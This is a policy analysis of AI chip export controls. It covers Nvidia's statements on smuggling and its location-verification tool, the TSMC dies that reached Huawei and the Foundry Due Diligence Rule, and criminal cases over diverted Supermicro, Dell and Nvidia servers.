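In May 2025, Huang told reporters in Taiwan that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (quoted in Transformer). By June, CNAS had counted six news outlets that had independently reported large-scale smuggling, including a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. Huang may have meant that Nvidia itself had found no evidence, but his statement was broader.

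Nvidia then had reason to doubt at least one customer. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang told the Senate this was because Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia examine some of the equipment during inspections of its data centres. Nvidia continued to play down the problem in public. When reports emerged that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using smuggled chips, it called the reports "far-fetched" but said it would investigate any credible tip.

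Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia in October 2026 whether Fleet Intelligence could be used against smuggling. Nvidia did not answer directly but sent a statement that governments and the media had found only "insignificant diversion", which it called "a drop in the bucket" beside China's domestic computing power. That comparison is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips provide about a third of all AI computing power in China.

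In an account MIT Technology Review published on 12 November, Foster said that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". He hadn't asked them why the company didn't adopt tracking voluntarily, so his account is evidence about feasibility but not much about motive. The CAIS Action Fund also states that Nvidia agrees it can verify location in software, but the group campaigns for the bill Foster sponsors, and its statement may not be independent of his.

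On 30 November, less than three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia itself described Fleet Intelligence as a way to verify chips' locations for government audits. Nvidia can't easily maintain that location checks are infeasible while requiring its customers to use one, but it can still argue that a tool that works for cooperative customers would fail against determined smugglers.

Huang's position changed during the same weeks. He resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that members of the House questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and that he admitted some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Two days later he told the Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

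His written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) is more careful. In it he says he believes Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer that it believed was diverting them or would do so. He presents Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, but adds that "no company alone can stop smuggling". When Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public and investors with his earlier statements, he answered, "It was not a lie," and said he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

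Whether that defence holds depends partly on documents that are not yet public. Gioino reports that a Republican senator is demanding letters from the Commerce Department that would show what the government had told Nvidia. Even if Huang believed what he says he did, his defence shows a weakness in relying on the designer, because a company that is responsible only for diversion it believes is happening has little reason to investigate.

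Outside estimates have meanwhile grown. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that, by their data, more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. If each accelerator needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of server power and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 to a million chips, well above Epoch AI's central estimate.

### AMD, the cloud companies and Chinese designers

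Among the other designers, AMD most resembles Nvidia. It sells accelerators to outside buyers, partly through the same server makers, so it also struggles to know who ends up with them. Public evidence of smuggled AMD chips is scarce, perhaps because Chinese developers mostly want Nvidia's. If only Nvidia's chips had a location check, some of that demand would shift to AMD, so a rule should cover both. The same landmark servers could check both companies' chips if each designer supplied its public keys.

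Tunguz attributes $60.1 billion of Nvidia's third-quarter data-centre revenue to the largest cloud companies and notes that they are building chips to replace Nvidia's. A cloud company that keeps its own chips in its own data centres already knows where they are and who rents them. A location feature would give it no new information, but would let a regulator check the company's claims. If the company began selling those chips to others, it would have the same problem as Nvidia from the first sale.

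BIS has no practical way to make Chinese designers such as Huawei and Cambricon add a feature, and little need to, since nobody has to smuggle their chips into China. They matter as competitors because, according to an argument reported by Transformer, foreign buyers who distrust tracked American chips might turn to Huawei. In 2025 Chinese chips were still far behind in quality and scale. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. But China reportedly planned to triple its production of AI chips the following year, so the argument may grow stronger.

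### Who could defeat a feature held here

An owner with years of physical access could attack the key inside a chip, but would need laboratory tools and would have to attack each chip separately. Fleet Intelligence is much easier to avoid, because its agent runs on the owner's server and the owner decides whether to run it. The tool therefore works best with companies that want to keep Nvidia's goodwill. Moving the check into signed firmware would stop the owner from altering it, though a dishonest owner could still keep the chip offline.

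An insider with access to Nvidia's firmware-signing key could do far more damage at once, and replacing a compromised key in chips already sold may be difficult or impossible. Losing the key that signs inventory reports would be less dangerous, because Nvidia plans to respond by issuing a new key, regenerating the old reports and signing them again. But auditors would have to learn of the change, or they might accept a forgery made with the old key. Nvidia does not publish its report signatures in a public log, although doing so could help outsiders spot a report the company never issued. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia would strengthen its physical and computer security, and that its chief security officer would now report directly to him.

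A designer can defeat the feature by not looking closely at missing servers. Nvidia currently writes the software, runs the service, signs the reports and sells the chips, so it could treat each missing server as a technical fault, and an outsider would have trouble proving otherwise. BIS could reduce that risk by receiving the signed reports directly and comparing them with a list of every serial number sold. Nvidia could supply the serial numbers, but often not the buyers' names for chips sold through server makers.

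## Foundries and packaging houses

A list of every accelerator sold is only as complete as the designer makes it. The foundry that prints the chips and the packaging house that assembles them could check it, since both know how many working parts they delivered. They are also the only firms that can refuse an illegal order before any chip exists. TSMC appears to have missed at least one such order, and much of the law on this tier is a response to that.

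### From design file to tested chip

The designer sends the foundry a file that describes the shape of every layer of the chip. The foundry turns the file into masks, plates that work rather like photographic negatives, and uses them to print the layers on a wafer one by one. For an advanced chip this takes about three months. A testing machine then touches each bare copy of the chip, called a die, with fine probes and records which dies work.

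The packaging house mounts high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast type of memory, beside the good dies. It then tests the finished packages and sorts them by speed.

Dies from the same masks are identical, so each one needs an identity after printing. Usually a testing machine blows tiny fuses inside the chip to record its production lot, its wafer and its position on the wafer. The same machine can install the secret key that the chip later uses to sign its replies. It is safer for the chip to generate its own key and release only the matching public key, because the packaging house then never holds the secret key. An employee who can edit the records could still add a public key that belongs to no real chip. Comparing the number of keys with the number of packages that passed the final test would expose this, provided different people keep the two records.

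| Task | When it happens | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Checking an order's size and purpose | Before printing | Honest answers about the end user |
| Refusing a customer | Before printing | Nothing |
| Counting good dies and finished chips | At both tests | Nothing |
| Recording an identity inside the chip | At either test | Fuses in the circuit design |
| Installing a key | Usually at the final test | Protected storage and a test program |
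| Engraving a serial number on the package | At packaging | Nothing, though it usually chooses the format |
| Timed replies, usage meters, licence checks | Fixed in the design | The whole feature |

A foundry cannot add a security circuit on its own, because it prints what is in the designer's file. It does add small structures to monitor quality, but it puts them in the strips between the dies, and cutting the wafer destroys them. A packaging house has a little more freedom, since it could wrap the chip in tamper-evident material without touching the silicon. But a separate security chip in the same package would work only if the designer had given the accelerator connections for it.

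Counting chips needs the least cooperation. Suppose Nvidia gave BIS the serial numbers of a million chips, and the packaging houses' records showed that 1,004,000 had passed the final test. Nvidia would have to account for the other 4,000, which might be engineering samples, unsold stock or unreported sales. The manufacturers already keep these figures for billing and to track defects, so the comparison would cost little, and it would reduce BIS's dependence on Nvidia's own list.

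### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

Since 2020, American rules have barred foundries that use American technology from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI accelerator and found a die made by TSMC. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* reports that TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments. TSMC also suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had reportedly ordered a matching chip.

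Nobody seriously disputes the origin of the die, but how it reached Huawei is still an allegation. TechSpot's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine* relays a Reuters report in which two unnamed people said that Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC. On that account, TSMC supplied Huawei unknowingly. Sophgo denies acting as an intermediary, according to heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*, and said in October 2024 that it had never had any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. PhoneArena's *U.S. will blacklist company whose TSMC chip was discovered* reports Huawei's position that TSMC has built no chips for it since the 2020 rules took effect.

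Huawei's statement could be literally true if TSMC built the chips for Sophgo. Old stock could innocently explain TSMC dies in the original Ascend 910, which came out in 2019, but it is a poor explanation for those in the 910B, which Huawei launched in 2022.

The number of dies is less certain than their origin. CSIS says Huawei allegedly procured more than two million TSMC chips through front companies. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* reports that the think tank's source was unnamed government officials, who said TSMC had made more than two million 910B logic dies and Huawei now had all of them. Huawei would still have needed HBM and packaging to turn each die into a finished accelerator.

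The possible penalty offers a rough check on that figure. TechSpot reports that the Commerce Department investigated TSMC's work for Sophgo and could fine TSMC more than $1 billion, under rules that allow fines of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. That implies orders worth at least $500 million. If a wafer cost about $10,000 and yielded 40 good dies, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, or two million dies. The wafer price and yield are assumptions, and the fine and the officials' count may come from the same investigation, so this shows only that the two numbers are consistent.

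A 910B is about a third as fast as an H100 on the regulators' measure, so if Huawei turned all two million dies into working accelerators, it would have the equivalent of roughly 650,000 H100s. That is almost exactly Epoch AI's central estimate for all the Nvidia chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

Washington reacted quickly, ordering TSMC on 11 November 2024 to stop shipping China advanced chips made with 7-nanometre or finer technology, according to PhoneArena. Smaller numbers mean newer processes that fit more transistors into the same area. In January 2025 BIS issued new rules for foundries and put Sophgo on its Entity List, which names companies that others need a licence to supply with controlled goods.

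None of the chip features proposed for Nvidia's products would have prevented this. Location pings and licence checks depend on the designer wanting, or at least accepting, a chip that restricts its later owners. Here Huawei was allegedly the real designer, and the company that placed the order was allegedly its front. Either could have left out any feature it disliked, and TSMC would have made the chip without it. TSMC also shipped only components, which could not answer a ping until they were built into a finished accelerator.

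TSMC might have caught the order by examining it more closely. It had made the original Ascend 910 for Huawei before the 2020 cut-off, so it may have had an older design to compare with Sophgo's. Half a billion dollars of large AI dies was also an unusual order from a company that, according to PhoneArena, typically sold to local governments and state-owned firms. Nobody has published what TSMC's staff asked Sophgo.

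### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

Foundries already had some duties before the Huawei case. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced computing chips and their subsidiaries to the Entity List, 13 companies in all. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* notes that foundries then needed a licence to ship chips to them or to anyone acting for them. A list of names does little to stop an unlisted front company. There was also a technical test, which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes as covering chips with 50 billion transistors and HBM. A foundry that ships bare dies never attaches the HBM, so it could easily miss that a chip would meet the test.

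The Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which BIS published on 16 January 2025 as *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, reversed the burden of proof. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains that when a foundry or packaging house wants to export an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes it is a controlled AI chip for data centres. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), the presumption covers logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or with transistors that rise above the flat surface of the silicon. This includes ordinary phone processors, but the presumption mostly does not apply to finished computers, which fall under other entries in the control list.

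The exporter can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- The designer has BIS's approval, or a temporary status called "authorised", and supplies a datasheet or signed statement that puts the chip's performance below the controlled level.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the package has no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029.
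- A packaging house with BIS's approval packages the chip and attests to the same facts.

The transistor limits come from ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. They are useful because a foundry can estimate the count without trusting its customer, by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 91 million, so a die reaches the 30 billion limit at around 330 square millimetres. The main die of the original Ascend 910 was about 456 square millimetres, which gives an estimate of roughly 41 billion transistors. If the dies Sophgo ordered were at least that large, the new test would have stopped them whatever Sophgo said they were for.

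The limit applies to the whole package because a designer can spread one processor over several small dies. Each die would look harmless to the foundry, and only the firm that assembles them would know the total. BIS therefore approves packaging houses as well as designers. The approach fails if an approved packaging house lies or is careless, but BIS can remove a firm from its list, and a large packaging company would lose far more from removal than it could earn from one suspect order.

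A foundry may rely on an approved designer's datasheet, but approval does not exempt the designer's chips from export control, so an H100 still needs a licence to go to China. BIS publishes the list of approved designers in its regulations (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). Authorised designers are companies that meet certain conditions but are not on that list. According to Wilson Sonsini, an American law firm, they must agree to give the foundry information, including a form on the vetting of their end users, which the foundry passes to BIS.

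After 13 April 2026, a company was to have authorised status for only 180 days, and only if it had applied for full approval. A Federal Register notice that month moved the date to 31 December 2026.

According to CSIS, the rule is meant to ensure that exporters classify chips correctly and to give BIS direct oversight of designers and packaging houses. The oversight may matter more in the long run. Before 2025, a company like Sophgo could be one of hundreds of customers known mainly to TSMC's sales staff. Now BIS also receives information about who designs such chips and who will use them.

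### What changed in November 2026

Some Chinese companies continued to get advanced chips from abroad legally. If an independent packaging and testing firm confirmed that a product fell outside the controls, the chips could ship without a licence, according to the Korean reporter 박 (2026) in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*. Washington worried that Chinese companies were using this fast track through shell companies in third countries, according to 이 (2026) in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*.

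The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, best known for limiting the rental of computing power, also gives some chip designers fewer ways to overcome the foundry presumption. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that these are designers in places where advanced AI chips require a licence. Morrison Foerster specifies that the change covers designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and that it depends on the location of the designer or of its ultimate parent's headquarters. A Chinese company therefore gains little by setting up a design subsidiary elsewhere, provided the foundry identifies the parent. The change probably also affects independent designers in Singapore and Malaysia, since the same rule added licence requirements for those countries.

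Shipping the chips to a different country no longer avoids the requirement either. A foundry or packaging house needs a licence to export such a designer's advanced chips to any country, according to 이 (2026) in *젠슨황發 美반도체 수출 규제에 삼성·TSCM도 부담*.

Samsung and TSMC both paused some shipments within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC will halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers get American licences. Chinese designers will mostly have to use the much older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. 박, citing the Financial Times, names two Samsung customers, Baidu's chip business Kunlun and TikTok's parent ByteDance. Samsung has not stopped everything it makes for them, and the scale of the pause is unknown.

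The rule also covers chips unrelated to data centres. Exporters could previously avoid the licence requirement for phone processors by showing that they were not for AI, and the rule restricts that option too. An industry source quoted by the Financial Times expected Washington to approve consumer phone chips, but thought the wait could seriously disrupt production. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and phone makers will presumably ask for an exemption.

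Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026) reports that several Chinese designers of AI chips were still using Samsung's and TSMC's supply chains before the new US rule. It predicts that the rule will hurt Chinese companies that build AI models and help China's own chip designers, foundries and equipment makers. SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, already makes dies for Huawei's Ascend chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of these dies a year if it gave them all its advanced capacity, and several million with a much smaller share. BIS cannot make SMIC refuse Huawei's orders, so a refusal by TSMC will matter less as SMIC's output grows.

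### How much this tier could carry

Of the jobs foundries could do in chip governance, they are best suited to refusing orders. TSMC, Samsung and Intel make nearly all the advanced chips produced outside China, so a government has to deal with only three companies. A new company cannot enter the business quietly, because an advanced factory costs tens of billions of dollars. A front company turned away by TSMC therefore has very few other foundries to try.

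TSMC's incentives also favour caution, at least since 2025. Orders worth $500 million would be about half a percent of its 2024 revenue, and the fine could be twice the value of the orders. TSMC is now more likely to err by turning away honest customers. A start-up in Malaysia with an unusual chip brings it little money and some legal risk, and it faces no fine for rejecting the order. A quick route to approved status for small designers would limit that harm.

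The foundries' location makes them harder for American regulators to oversee. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but most of its production is in Taiwan, and Samsung's is mostly in South Korea. BIS has authority over both companies because they depend on American tools and software. To inspect their records or question their staff, however, it needs the companies and their governments to cooperate. Taiwan and South Korea have mostly cooperated, although Korean press coverage of the November rule focused on the damage to the country's foundry and packaging firms.

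Foundries can do almost nothing about the smuggling of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia is a legitimate customer, and a server bound for a front company in Malaysia contains the same chips as one bound for Microsoft. Neither TSMC nor the packager sees the chips after delivery. Investigators could use the two companies' production records to confirm that a seized chip is genuine and find out when it was made, but they would need Nvidia's sales records to identify the buyer.

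The Huawei case came to light because an outside laboratory took apart a finished product. Governments could routinely buy new Chinese accelerators and pay for teardowns to check who made the dies. Teardowns would reveal a diversion only after it had happened, perhaps two years and a million dies later. A readable production identity in each die would then help trace it to a customer and order. A front company has no reason to include one, but a foundry could refuse to print any large AI chip that lacks it.

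## Board makers, server integrators and the resale of servers

Most public criminal cases over smuggled accelerators center on a sale in which the buyer lied to the seller, usually a server integrator or reseller, about where the hardware would go. These firms have the last good chance to stop such a sale before the hardware reaches the buyer, and the prosecutions show in some detail how they missed that chance.

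### What these firms could add

For Nvidia's most powerful chips, the board makers are mostly contractors. They mount each chip on a module and often fix eight modules to a circuit board called a baseboard, which Nvidia sells to integrators. A contractor could fit a security chip beside the accelerator to check its firmware at start-up, and one H100 card already has such a chip. The contractor could also report how many boards failed testing, because a rejected board that someone repairs and sells would otherwise be missing from all sales records. Nvidia could write both duties into its contracts, and there are only one or two dozen firms to supervise.

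Integrators have more options. They can put a seal or a switch on the server's lid, keep a register of which modules went into which server, hide a tracker in the crate, or send someone to check that the customer still has the servers. Most data-centre servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that runs even when the main processors are off. Technicians use it to restart a machine or read its temperature remotely. An integrator could program it to log each opening of the lid and to list the accelerators present each time the server starts. If accelerators went missing from that list, the integrator would have reason to contact the customer.

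Dell already sells an option called Secured Component Verification. The factory signs a list of the server's parts, and the customer's software compares that list with the parts in the machine when it arrives. Dell designed this to protect buyers from tampering in transit. Export enforcers would use the same list to check on the buyer, which is harder because the buyer can decline to run the comparison, even though they can't alter the signed list.

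Repair requests also provide information, because a customer who asks for a spare part has to give a serial number and an address. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, according to Fortune (2026). Smugglers' customers therefore lose the manufacturer's support, but some can get repairs elsewhere. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in China specialised in repairing Nvidia's banned chips, one of them handling up to 500 a month.

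### Why the accelerator can leave the server behind

Technicians have to be able to replace failed accelerator modules, so any owner can take them out of a server. Nvidia also designs its baseboards to fit many integrators' servers, so Dell, Supermicro or a company in Shenzhen that has received a baseboard without its server can build around the same part.

The accelerators also account for most of a server's price. In the $120 million order for 2,400 H100s that CNAS described, each eight-chip server cost about $400,000, including $240,000 for eight H100s at $30,000 each. A smuggler who left the case, seal, management controller and ordinary processors in Malaysia would still have the most valuable parts, and they would be smaller and lighter to carry than the whole server.

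Nvidia's newer rack-scale systems are harder to split up because 72 accelerators share one cooling system and one fast internal network, but a smuggler can still move a whole rack.

Serial-number registers fail at the same point. If an integrator records only the number on the server's case, that record stays with the case when someone moves the accelerators to another machine. The integrator would have to record the identity that each accelerator can prove with a cryptographic signature, which it could read electronically during the final factory test. The register would then still describe the chips after a move, although it couldn't show where they were.

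Each resale adds an invoice and perhaps a signed statement about the end user, but nothing physical to the server. The prosecutions show how easily people produce such documents.

### The Supermicro-linked case

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people connected with Supermicro, a Californian server integrator. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* calls only "the U.S. Manufacturer".

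Prosecutors allege that the scheme worked like this:

1. Liaw and Chang, who worked with brokers for customers in China, told executives at a Southeast Asian company which servers to order. The prosecutors call this buyer Company-1.
2. Company-1's executives and the defendants gave Supermicro false records showing Company-1 as the end user, so that Supermicro would approve the orders.
3. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
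4. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Journalists often mistake this total for the amount diverted. Prosecutors gave a figure for the diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of servers assembled in the United States went to China. At $400,000 each, that would be about 1,300 servers holding some 10,000 accelerators. The $510 million equals about 9 percent of the $5.76 billion in revenue that Supermicro reported for that whole quarter, which gives an idea of how much an integrator could lose by questioning such a customer closely.

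Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's purchases grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang allegedly worked with Company-1 to control what auditors could see, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped to produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. KEYT, a Californian television station, reports that one auditor was away at entertainment paid for by Company-1 while Sun sent him photographs and videos.

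According to prosecutors, the servers Sun photographed were non-working replicas. The defendants had set up thousands of them in warehouses where Company-1 claimed to store the real Supermicro servers, which had already gone to China. Supermicro audited one of these warehouses in August 2025. The same replicas allegedly reappeared when the US Commerce Department came to inspect Company-1's purchases in December. Before that visit, Sun and another broker moved labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and packed them in Supermicro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this, and prosecutors published the pictures.

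The compliance staff noticed that a customer was buying more than it could plausibly use, and they had the power to stop shipments. They failed because the people allegedly in on the scheme outranked them. A rule like Nvidia's new one, under which the chief compliance officer also reports to the board, would have been only a partial remedy at Supermicro, because Liaw sat on its board.

A warehouse full of boxed servers was itself odd, because accelerators lose value every month. $2.5 billion worth of them would be about 50,000 chips, which would need roughly 75 to 100 megawatts to run. A company can forge a lease for a building of that size, but it would struggle to fake the electricity supply. An auditor might have learned more by asking the local power company about the connection than by walking round the warehouse.

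A replica also could not give the signed reply that location pings rely on. Even if the defendants had mixed in genuine machines, so that one server in ten was real, an auditor who asked five random servers for a signature would have had only a 1 in 100,000 chance (0.1^5) of finding all five genuine. Timing the replies would catch a replica that passed the request on to a genuine chip in China. Testing five machines would take a day and require a suitable power supply, because such a server can draw around 10 kilowatts.

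### Where that case stands

Supermicro calls itself a victim, and its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the defendants had deceived it. Liaw resigned from the board, and in April 2026 the independent directors began an investigation with outside lawyers and forensic accountants. Fortune (2026) notes that the company had broken export-control rules before. Its shares fell by about 12 percent in the hours after the arrests. The risk of such a fall gives integrators a strong reason to avoid these cases, though it may do little to restrain an individual manager with sales to make.

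Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to the three conspiracy charges in the original indictment and a fourth count, conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea doesn't bind Liaw, who denies the charges, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. According to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, Liaw will go on trial in March 2027 instead of November 2026 because a grand jury subpoena to Supermicro may bear on his defence. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

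On 8 December 2026, the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced a new indictment that adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao as a defendant alongside Liaw and Chang. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) describes him as the head of an unnamed Chinese electronics company. Prosecutors now allege that the conspirators diverted servers partly on behalf of the cloud company Megaspeed and its customers. Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025. The Associated Press' *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) also describes Shao as acting for Megaspeed. No court has ruled on these allegations.

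### Six other cases

Prosecutors in three countries have brought cases over similar sales. The table shows the stage at which the seller lost, or nearly lost, control of the hardware.

| Case | Where control was lost | Who was allegedly involved | What the checks did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai companies (Georgia, March 2026) | Nowhere, because neither sale went through | Three brokers using Thai companies' names | The seller noticed an odd email; the chip maker could not verify the end user |
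| Operation Gatekeeper (Texas, 2025) | Resale inside the United States | A Houston company and its owner, who pleaded guilty; two other businessmen | False buyers got past the sellers; agents later seized more than $50 million in chips |
| Florida front company (November 2025) | Resale inside the United States | Four people, a Tampa front company and an Alabama supplier | Two shipments got through; agents stopped two more |
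| Lui (California, October 2026) | Resale by a small US technology company | The company's owner | False paperwork got past the checks for about two years |
| Dell and Supermicro servers (Singapore, February 2025) | The integrators' sales to companies in Singapore | Three men | Statements about the end user got past the sellers |
| Flying Tiger (Taiwan, August 2026) | The integrator's sale to a local buyer, with the designer's approval | Staff of Nvidia, Supermicro and a distributor, among others | Buyer list, documents and site visit all failed; authorities seized 56 of 130 servers |

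The Thai case is the best evidence that a check by sellers can work, though it rests on criminal complaints, which a judge approves on less evidence than a trial needs. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers, priced at about $170 million, from a Californian hardware company in October 2023, supposedly for a company in Thailand. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate stating that the servers weren't going there, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

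He then asked the seller to copy two associates into an email about the compliance review. The seller noticed that one of them worked for a company based in China and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. In February the chipmaker tried and failed to verify the Thai end user, and the sale collapsed. Two months later English tried the same seller again, allegedly on behalf of a different Thai company, with an order for 500 servers and a new signed certificate, but that deal also failed.

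The seller and the chip maker together turned down a very large order, so firms that profit from sales don't always ignore warning signs. The written certificate gave no protection, since English allegedly signed false ones twice. A careless email and someone outside the deal who tried to find the customer stopped the order. English did not surrender to federal authorities until March 2026, more than two years after the chip maker had doubts.

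In two of the American cases, the sellers thought their buyers were domestic, so an exporter's compliance staff never had anything to examine. In Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million of the funding came by wire from China. Hsu was due to be sentenced in February 2026.

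Prosecutors allege that another man in that case, Fanyue Gong, used straw purchasers, who buy on someone else's behalf and hide the fact. These buyers allegedly told suppliers that the goods were for American customers, or for countries where exports needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and the shipping papers described the contents as generic computer parts. A third man, Benlin Yuan, ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. He allegedly recruited people to inspect the mislabelled GPUs for a Hong Kong logistics firm. According to the criminal complaint against him, which the Justice Department (2025) filed that November, the conspiracy began in November 2023.

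The Florida case follows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* names four defendants, all living in the United States. Prosecutors allege that they bought GPUs through a Tampa company that called itself a real-estate business but never dealt in real estate. One defendant allegedly supplied GPUs through his own electronics firm in Alabama. About 400 older A100 chips allegedly reached China through third countries. Agents disrupted two later shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

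These cases matter for the Chip Security Act, whose requirements would apply to exported accelerators. A chip sold to a company in Tampa isn't an export when it leaves the seller. If designers put the mechanism only in chips that they or their customers export openly, smugglers would have another reason to buy in the United States. Putting it in every chip would remove that incentive and probably simplify manufacturing.

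Greg Lui's case shows that prosecutions can come years after the shipments. According to CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million worth of computer* (2026), Lui used his company, Earthmade Computer, to buy goods and ship them to China without licences in 2023 and 2024. Agents arrested him on 1 October 2026. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges false paperwork and shipments through third countries, and an FBI official said the Chinese government was the buyer. If accelerators last about three years, as O'Gara and colleagues assume, servers shipped in 2023 were near the end of their working lives when Lui was arrested. A prosecution can punish the seller and deter others, but it comes too late to affect the buyer's use of the servers.

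In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly telling Dell and Supermicro, falsely, that the servers they supplied would stay with the authorised end user. Reuters later reported that the transactions totalled $390 million. Singapore's home affairs minister said that the servers had gone on to Malaysia and that investigators did not know whether they had stayed there. Singapore does not itself enforce American export rules, but it could prosecute the men because the alleged crime was lying to the seller in the end-user statement.

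### How insiders got 130 servers past two companies

The sellers in the Taiwanese case had good rules. According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), anyone buying servers with Nvidia's B300 GPUs had to be on Nvidia's list of approved customers, give Nvidia and Supermicro documents about the end user, and agree not to resell the servers. If an order was for more than eight servers, staff from both companies had to visit the site. Prosecutors said in a statement that the defendants were "fully aware" of these rules, the Taipei Times (2026) reported.

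Prosecutors allege that Flying Tiger Technology, a server seller, got onto the approved list, though they have not disclosed how, and then ordered 130 servers. Flying Tiger said the servers would go into a data centre run by Chief Telecom, which rents out space, but Chief Telecom lacked the electricity and bandwidth for that many. At a rule of thumb of 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per accelerator, 130 eight-chip servers would need roughly 1.6 to 2.1 megawatts. The defendants include a project manager at Chief Telecom and a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office. The Nvidia manager allegedly told the company that the verification was complete. Nvidia approved the order, and on that basis Supermicro agreed to sell.

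Two companies had checked the customer on paper, but both relied on one man's word that the check had happened. Two sales managers at Supermicro and the chief executive of Albatron, one of its distributors, also allegedly helped, either by finding Chinese buyers or by going along with the sale for a share of the money.

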